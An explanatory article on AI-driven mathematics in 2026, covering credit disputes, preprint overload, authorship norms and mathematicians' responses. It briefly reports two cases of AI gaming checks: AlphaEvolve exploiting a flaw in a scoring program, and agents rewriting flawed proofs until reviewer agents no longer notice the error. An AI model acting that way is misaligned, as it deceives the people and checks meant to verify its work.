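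Simpler proofs are easier to extend. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* and *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026) both cite the simpler versions by Banks, Green and Kerr, and the second extends the question to larger number systems. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited others to use AI to explore how the new arguments bear on the older tenth discriminant problem. He said he aimed to improve human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it.

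This result was a favorable case because the original was so short. The quasi-Riemann paper has 199 pages, and Alpöge's attempt at a prose version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages. On 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed that day's results from most to least "digested". A proof that an ideal fluid can break down without an outside force came first, with a readable manuscript and a Lean version, and the Riemann proof came last.

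### Preprint servers and referees

Mathematicians usually post papers on arXiv, a preprint server, before a journal reviews them. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

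Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They passed 40,000 in November too, since the server numbers each month's papers in order and *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026) received a number above 40,000 that month. A cap on each person does little if the growth comes from more people submitting. These totals also cover physics, computer science and other fields, so they do not measure AI-written mathematics.

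At two papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. OpenAI put them in its own repository and says it is still looking for one run by the mathematical community. Green and van Dijk posted their Landau–Siegel papers on Hexagon, another preprint server. One of Hexagon's October preprints is numbered 466, so if Hexagon also counts in order, it received hundreds of papers that month.

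Refereeing capacity is harder to expand than storage. First Proof needed thirty specialists to grade 39 solutions in June. Having two referees each spend a week on each of the 419 OpenAI manuscripts without a complete Lean proof would take about 16 person-years. To share the work, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's write-ups in a shared repository. They are also recruiting reviewers for each field.

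## Is the result new, and who gets the credit?

Referees and Lean can both accept a proof that repeats something another mathematician worked out years ago. Mistaken claims of novelty date back to at least the autumn of 2025, and in 2026 mathematicians and AI companies also began to argue over who deserved credit for results that were new.

### Solutions that somebody already had

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the Erdős problems website and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

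GPT-5's literature search was useful, but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on X that the model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had solved them itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site had listed the problems as open only because it lacked a reference to a solution. Weil deleted the post.

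Erdős problem 397 is a subtler case, because the model did produce a proof. It concerns the central binomial coefficients C(2n, n), which count the ways to choose n objects from 2n and begin 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro showed that there are infinitely many, using this identity for every whole number a from 2 upwards, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1:

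C(2a, a) · C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) · C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) · C(4a, 2a) · C(2c + 2, c + 1)

For a = 2, it becomes 6 × 924 × C(98, 49) = 20 × 70 × C(100, 50). You can check this without working out the two huge numbers, because C(100, 50) is 2 × 99/50 = 3.96 times C(98, 49), and 6 × 924 is also 3.96 times 20 × 70.

The proof was correct, and Aristotle translated it into Lean. But the question had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team, so whoever set the test must have had a solution.

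### Why a model can repeat an idea without citing it

If one paper introduces a trick and thirty later papers reuse it, training makes a model better at writing the trick down but doesn't mark which paper came first. The model may therefore use the trick in a proof without giving a source. If asked for one, a model without a search tool generates the citation as it would any other text, so the citation can be wrong or invented.

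A model that presents a known idea without citing its source may have copied the idea from its training data or worked it out for itself. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because they cannot search the training data. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence of copying, though it still deprives somebody of credit. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, said the solutions submitted in the second round had "a lot of missing citations". Howlett reports that Williams added, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism."

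Mathematicians have a convention that avoids the question of where an idea came from. Someone who finds an idea independently still cites the paper that had it first. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies ask the companies to follow the same convention. (AGMAI is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.)

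### Where literature searches fail

A careful search for earlier results now usually begins with a language model that has a search tool, or with a theorem search engine such as Matlas. People then read the papers it finds and decide whether any of them answers the same question. Such a search reduced Google DeepMind's count of new solutions to Erdős problems from nine to five.

Tao's wiki gives a rough idea of how often earlier work is overlooked at first. It lists 81 Erdős problems on which AI worked without significant human help and without building on known results. For 24 of them (30%), people later found similar earlier work.

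Searches fail partly because mathematicians state the same fact in many ways. A published theorem may settle an open problem as a special case without mentioning it, and a competition question may use different notation and another language. The earlier work may also be in an unlikely place. The organizers of First Proof tested their February questions on language models to make sure that no answers were in the training data. Soon after the release, a partial proof of the question set by Martin Hairer, one of the organizers, turned up in an archived copy of his own website, where he had overlooked it. No search can find an argument that somebody worked out but never wrote up.

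### Buckmaster and Alpöge against OpenAI

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations was about unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had adopted the forcing method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In August 2026, they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to solve the forced Euler problem, proving that a smooth outside force can make a fluid without viscosity break down. Buckmaster describes the work as a private collaboration, separate from both employers.

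OpenAI says it started on 1 September, when its staff heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents first solved a version of the Euler problem without a force, which persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The agents had a proof on 5 September. OpenAI contacted the pair the next day because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced its result publicly on 8 September, 12 hours after Buckmaster's announcement.

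Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." According to Howlett, Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way, but OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes follows a method similar to the pair's.

The similarity is not strong evidence that OpenAI copied the pair. OpenAI had assigned some groups of agents to versions C and D of the official problem, both of which allow a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic approach. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumors prompted the company to start. A company that spends millions of dollars on a problem because it hears that others are close can overtake them without seeing their work.

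The more serious question was whether the pair's drafts had reached the model. Buckmaster says they put all of them into Codex, and that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He also wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

On 8 September OpenAI said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later it issued a stronger denial, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, including its training. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports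 that OpenAI added this denial to its own account.

The two months cover the period in which the pair got their main results, though they had been working on the project for longer. There is no public evidence that their drafts influenced the model, but outsiders cannot check the denial. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would help them check it: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and the agents' logs. The plan matters because OpenAI says that by default it does not train on enterprise customers' data, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

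### What OpenAI offered the pair

The two sides also disagree about their private talks on 6 September. Buckmaster says that OpenAI made two proposals. In the first, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and acknowledge the model. He declined both. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and, when Buckmaster said he would go public, asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

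TNW reports that Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He had said things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Bubeck apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had taken it back during the call. His first message to Alpöge offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the result. No independent party has checked either account.

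In the same message, Bubeck wrote that the model needed "very little human input". Buckmaster disputes this, and OpenAI's own description partly supports him. Its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, prompted the agents with the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much of the mathematics. The two positions are compatible if organizing a search counts as a separate contribution from supplying ideas.

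### Credit for earlier work

Both sides relied on an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had priority on the forced Euler problem, but its announcement did not name Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists drew a similar complaint, though it didn't involve private drafts. The outside experts who accepted the proof found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. A Lean proof can't settle such complaints, because it lists every theorem it uses but not the people whose ideas made the argument possible.

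### Who is the author?

An author's name on a mathematics paper has traditionally meant that this person had the ideas and takes responsibility for them. When an AI generates a proof, the person who takes responsibility for it may not have had the ideas.

When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it argued that attribution should reflect how a result was produced. It said that naming people as authors when a system generated the entire proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the papers and took responsibility for their correctness, but did not claim credit for the arguments.

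AGMAI starts from the older norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI recommends that they post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, like any other author. It has separate recommendations for proofs that nobody understands yet.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a paper can state that a model found the argument and also name a person who will explain and defend it. Similarly, one of Anthropic's manuscripts lists Claude as the author and names two people responsible for communicating the result. A proof that nobody can explain is a harder case. OpenAI can take responsibility for correctness by withdrawing faulty papers, as it did with three in October, but that doesn't provide someone who can answer questions about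 a proof at a seminar.

In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) conclude that mathematicians must rethink authorship and scientific recognition. They also propose two principles that bear directly on the Codex dispute: unpublished research needs protection by default, and people with privileged access to others' research must not exploit it.

### Who gets the prize?

The problem of credit also affects prize money. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for Navier–Stokes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who, if anyone, should receive the $1 million, and under its rules it has at least two years after publication to decide.

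It isn't clear whether Alpöge's Lean files or the prose version by Baiying Liu, who neither steered the search nor proposed the decisive steps, would count as the publication. Credit for a Millennium problem was contentious even when only humans were involved. Grigori Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, saying that Richard Hamilton's contribution was as great as his own.

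### What mathematicians ask of the laboratories

Mathematicians began to organize before the Navier–Stokes dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared on 2 June. One concern behind it was secrecy. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof's olympiad results.

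On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, reproduced it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes the declaration as reflecting many mathematicians' growing alarm.

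Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but the attempt led him to discover a pattern in the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 differ by 7, 19, 37, 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18, 24, and those differ by 6 every time. Gowers therefore accepts that people learn from problems they can't solve. But some mathematicians, including Gowers, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

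Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected more strongly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well" because mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before. For instance, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully.

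AGMAI grew out of OpenAI's response to the declaration. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group that includes Gowers and Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from a duty of confidentiality. The group, which can only advise, asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September.

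It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use. Since it does not expect them to stop at once, it also sets out how they should release results in the meantime. For each result, it asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks companies to explain how they came to use AI on that problem, a question at the center of the Navier–Stokes dispute. Companies that release many results together should say how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the models failed to solve.

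AGMAI also wants companies to fund, but not direct, the work of understanding their results. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide how to spend the money. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, gives fellowships and conferences as examples and notes that the group also wants equal access to the technology so that science does not divide into tiers.

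In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that university departments change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. It also recommends crediting people who take part in large collaborations.

### What the laboratories have done

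OpenAI said in September that it was working with AGMAI on how to review and communicate its results. Its release of 722 manuscripts came a week after the recommendations, and it met some of them in part:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Citations of the papers that introduced the ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, and said it was looking for one run by mathematicians |
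| Reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave an average computing time, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs of the main result for 42% of the manuscripts |
| The number of failed attempts | Said that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Money for the work of understanding | Promised funds for workshops |
| No advanced problems on closed models | Refused |

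The figure of 4,000 is progress, because most earlier announcements didn't give the number of attempts. But it doesn't show how many of the failures were on problems as hard as the ones the model solved, which is what AGMAI wanted to know.

Anthropic has published one agent's transcript, and Alpöge released a note on the search for the Riemann proof. Google DeepMind published figures for Aletheia's whole run on the Erdős problems, including failures, before AGMAI existed.

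## Where does human work still matter?

How much credit people deserve depends on how much of the work they still do, which varies by stage of research. Runge (2026) argues in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that machines now outdo the strongest human mathematicians at both finding and checking proofs. If so, people's remaining work is mostly deciding what to ask and understanding the answers, which machines have also started to do.

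### Choosing and stating the problem

People posed nearly all the famous questions that AI settled in 2026, and they usually decided when to use a model on them. Models can sort through existing questions, as Gemini did when it picked 500 conjectures about integer sequences. But Liu warns that a model will not flag that the version it solved is uninteresting, or check whether a colleague is already working on the problem. He asks mathematicians not to use AI to finish a result whose main strategy somebody else has presented in a seminar.

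People also still help state the problem. They wrote AlphaEvolve's scoring programs, and when the search exploited a flaw in one, they had to notice the suspicious score and fix the program. An agent can draft a statement in Lean, but someone has to check that it matches what the mathematicians meant.

### What a hint changes

In the study of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve almost always did much better when the prompt contained a good piece of expert advice. One example is the ±1 sequence problem, although AlphaEvolve fell far short of the optimum there even with advice. The task is to keep every sum x_d + x_2d + … + x_kd in a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … between −2 and 2. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200. The researchers then suggested sequences that are nearly multiplicative, meaning that x_ab = x_a · x_b with few exceptions, and it reached 380 in the same time. If the rule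 holds exactly, then

x_d + x_2d + … + x_kd = x_d · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k)

so a sequence that keeps the sums starting at x₁ small keeps all the others small too.

AlphaEvolve tended to get as much as it could out of the advice it was given while keeping to its gist, so a poor hint could keep it searching in the wrong place. Showing the system less sometimes helped. When the researchers wanted a program that works for every n, they showed it earlier solutions only for small n, which seemed to encourage more general ideas. They report individual cases and do not compare results with and without advice across all 67 problems.

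Hints can also save time on a problem that an agent can solve without them. Pharos took almost 20 hours to find its new proof related to the Hartshorne conjecture. Liu reports that Pharos found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes when experts gave it hints at the start, though this compares only two runs.

Human guidance seems to have mattered more for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge chose the setting in which Claude searched. But on the Manin constant conjecture, the model alone needed guidance that a better harness made unnecessary. Machines can therefore do some of the guiding as well.

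### A workbench for mathematicians

Google DeepMind has built a system around steering. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe how a session works:

1. The user uploads papers and explains the problem. A coordinator agent asks questions and waits until the user has approved a research question and a list of goals.
2. The coordinator assigns the goals to separate workstreams. One might search the literature while another writes a program or attempts a proof.
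3. Reviewer agents check the results. A coding agent cannot declare its program finished until the tests pass, and a workstream cannot finish its report until every reviewer approves.
4. If a workstream gets stuck, the coordinator tells the user and may ask for an idea. The user can also step in at any time.

Margin notes in the reports show where claims came from. The system also records failed attempts so that people and agents can learn from them.

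Marc Lackenby used it on a question about finite groups. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the relations they obey. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if dropping any one relation makes the group infinite. For example, one generator a with the relation a² = 1 gives a group of two elements, and without the relation the group is infinite, so this presentation is just finite. The relations a⁴ = 1 and a⁶ = 1 together give the same group, but that presentation isn't just finite, because dropping either relation leaves a group of six or four elements. Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups, asks whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

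One workstream first found presentations that aren't just finite, then recognized that these didn't answer the question, since a group can have many presentations. During the review, a reviewer agent proposed a way to prove that the answer is yes. The resulting draft had a gap, and the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, found a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it, and realized from the reviewer's criticism how to fill the gap. He later generalized the result and added examples.

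Lackenby concluded that the system works best when the user knows the area. A user without that knowledge would probably have discarded a proof marked as incorrect.

Two other mathematicians used the system differently. Gergely Bérczi wanted to show that certain sequences of coefficients are positive and log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its neighbors, as in 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. He first wrote a note on the background, the known methods and a possible direction that AlphaEvolve had hinted at. The system found that one conjecture fails for n = 1 and n = 2, and produced proofs of two corrected or original statements. People were still checking these proofs when the paper came out. Semon Rezchikov used the system to get a key lemma for a technical question about Hamiltonian systems, which describe motion in physics. He also quickly found that another idea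 was a dead end, and said he "could have easily spent a week" on it otherwise.

Google DeepMind chose these three cases, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. Bérczi expects skill with such tools to set some mathematicians apart from others.

The system also set a record on Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a set of problems designed as short research projects with known answers. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside it, had solved 19%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers could not see them. But the system had no limit on how much text it generated, so it probably cost more to run than its competitors. The test also removed the conversation with the user, so it measured what the agents can do alone, not how much they help a mathematician.

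### Checking and explaining

Software such as Lean's kernel and OSVerify now does much of the checking. But Zheng and colleagues describe a problem with agents that check one another. An agent that cannot repair a flawed argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. This is rare, but people also find such arguments hard to work through, so the errors that reach a human reader may be the hardest to find.

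AI has taken over less of the work of explaining results. When Rethlas refuted a conjecture about matroid polynomials, people had to find the general method behind its counterexample and work out what it meant geometrically. Liu ranks those who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others as contributing most to human understanding of it, followed by those who use the tools to solve the problem and then, far behind, those who build the tools.

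Yet models help with explanations too. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, points out that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample drew on AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this with a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but the result doesn't show how well the novice plays.

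The comparison fits people who only pass on a model's explanation better than people who rework the argument themselves, as Banks did with the Landau–Siegel proof. Reworking the argument lets them answer questions about it and notice when the model is wrong.

### Can machines build theories?

A theory is a set of definitions and general theorems that lets mathematicians treat many problems in the same way. The definition of a group, for instance, lets one theorem apply both to the symmetries of a cube and to arithmetic modulo a prime. Many mathematicians expect building theories to remain human work for longer than proving theorems. In February 2026, Martin Hairer said he hadn't seen a language model come up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (quoted in the blog Computational Complexity, 2026).

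Liu treats theory building by machines as an open question and observes that current systems mostly combine known techniques. A new theory may need an idea that can't be reached by combining them.

Liu describes two difficulties for research in general that probably apply to theory building as well. Papers record finished proofs but leave out most of the intuition and failed attempts behind them, so models have little of this to learn from. It is also hard to tell whether a partial result is meaningful, and a half-built theory lacks the clear goal that a proof attempt has.

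These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't prove that machines can't do it. The blog post that quoted Hairer noted that its author would have said a few months earlier that AI had yet to prove a new theorem. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) predicts that anyone who thinks AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

Pharos has already produced a small framework. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch were studying two problems, one about networks of straight segments in which the pulls at every junction cancel, and the other about point particles that collide like billiard balls. The problems are similar because momentum also balances at every collision.

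Pharos first failed to improve Shelley's construction. Given one of Bosch's papers and a new lower bound, it improved an upper bound from faster than exponential to exponential (growth like bⁿ for a fixed base b) in about an hour. Bosch then suggested that one framework might cover both problems. In another half hour to an hour, Pharos wrote a manuscript that used Hamiltonian mechanics to unify them under a single definition.

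Pharos then narrowed the range for the best base b, raising the lower bound from 2^(1/3), about 1.26, to 3^(1/4), about 1.32, for a relaxed version of the problem, and cutting the upper bound from 8 to 3.98. Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude Fable. They report that Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to find a common framework.

The agent came up with the definition that makes the framework work, so models can now contribute concepts as well as prove theorems about concepts that people supply. But it was Bosch who suspected that a common framework existed, and this is often the hard part of building a theory. The framework unifies two problems, so it is also far smaller than the theories that organize whole fields. Its value depends on whether other mathematicians use it, and it is only weeks old.

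Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist, expects "taste" in choosing which questions to study to become the human ability that is hardest to replace, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The evidence on taste is limited. Some AI models predict how interesting people will find a competition problem, but their ratings are much less reliable for problems that models wrote.

### What early-career mathematicians say

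Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, planned a small questionnaire for their own department. It spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered. Their *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* appeared on 29 October, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports the main figures:

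| Question | More negative | More positive |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Chance of a tenured job | 76% harder to get | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

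Respondents use the tools anyway. About 17% of them pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, according to DeepTech, and many fear falling behind without it. Some no longer discuss unfinished work or list future directions in their papers. One respondent described a visitor who had agreed to work on a group's problem without AI, then emailed the group an AI-generated proof a few days later.

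More than half of the respondents would leave mathematics if the job consisted only of digesting AI proofs. Some doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young researchers to do this work, and expected machines to take it over too. Respondents more often chose mathematics to understand a subject deeply, or to create and appreciate beauty, than to solve problems.

The sample is not random, and people who are worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Some who expect to leave may also stay. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* gives a different impression. Its reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to well-known professors, and was surprised by how many were optimistic. But the interviews took place around the beginning of August, before most of the year's largest results.

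Senior mathematicians also disagree. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a "fantastic tool" at this stage of a career, with uses that include proving and formalizing theorems, writing software and proofreading exams. Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics might be lost entirely. Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians for *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching* and found no common view.

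### Changing what counts, or refusing AI

The report of October's Harvard summit accepts that AI will stay and proposes changing how mathematicians judge one another. For decades, departments have mainly rewarded people for being the first to prove a theorem. Harvard CMSA wants departments to give this less weight, especially when an AI tool could produce the argument with little effort, and to also credit clear explanations, new questions, formalization, and independent proofs or partial results that overlap with AI-generated work.

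Some of its proposals could take effect in the current hiring season. Candidates could submit explanatory videos, and departments could accept research statements that don't mention future plans. That would spare applicants from publicizing ideas that someone else could hand to an AI. The report also recommends preserving ways to contribute without AI tools, and states that authors remain responsible for understanding their papers in detail even if they use Lean or an AI reviewer.

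Such changes need money as well as goodwill. In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million program for workshops, standards and the checking of AI-assisted results. DeepTech quotes a comment on Tao's blog that the money would fund only a few dozen two-year postdoc positions.

Weinreich argues for "total opposition" instead because, in Weinreich's view, mathematicians value the practice of solving problems more than the solutions, so a paper matters mainly as evidence that its author fully understands some piece of mathematics. If a model can write the paper, the paper is no longer evidence of that, and an author who lets the model write it misses the understanding that comes from writing. Weinreich adds that universities will struggle to justify paying people to type prompts, and that helping AI companies makes mathematicians partly responsible for the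 dangers of AI.

Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion decisions. Journals could also replace authorship with co-ownership, which anyone could claim, even after publication, by demonstrating an author's level of understanding. About 150 mathematicians wrote in response to Weinreich's essay. Their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members in late September.

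Windows on Theory asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that used AI. This question has been much harder to avoid since November, because any paper that relies on the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem now depends on a proof found with Claude. Weinreich's strongest point is that papers no longer show what their authors understand, but this doesn't require a ban. The Harvard report accepts much of Weinreich's point and asks departments to look for other evidence of understanding.

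### Deciding whether to publish

A correct, new and important result can still be dangerous to publish. Much of the encryption that protects messages and payments relies on problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. A fast way to do that would be a great theorem, but anyone who read it could break the encryption. Lean could check the proof, but people would still have to decide who should see it.

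In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders cannot check this threat assessment while the findings stay private.

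The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival can find the same weakness, a pause leaves the danger in place and delays finding out which systems need replacing.

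Recent mathematics gives her premise some support. Rival companies announced proofs of VP ≠ VNP within a day of each other and disproofs of the unit-distance conjecture only days apart. Secrecy may therefore provide only a short delay. Even a short delay is useful if engineers use it to replace vulnerable systems, but they can do that only if the companies tell them what to replace.
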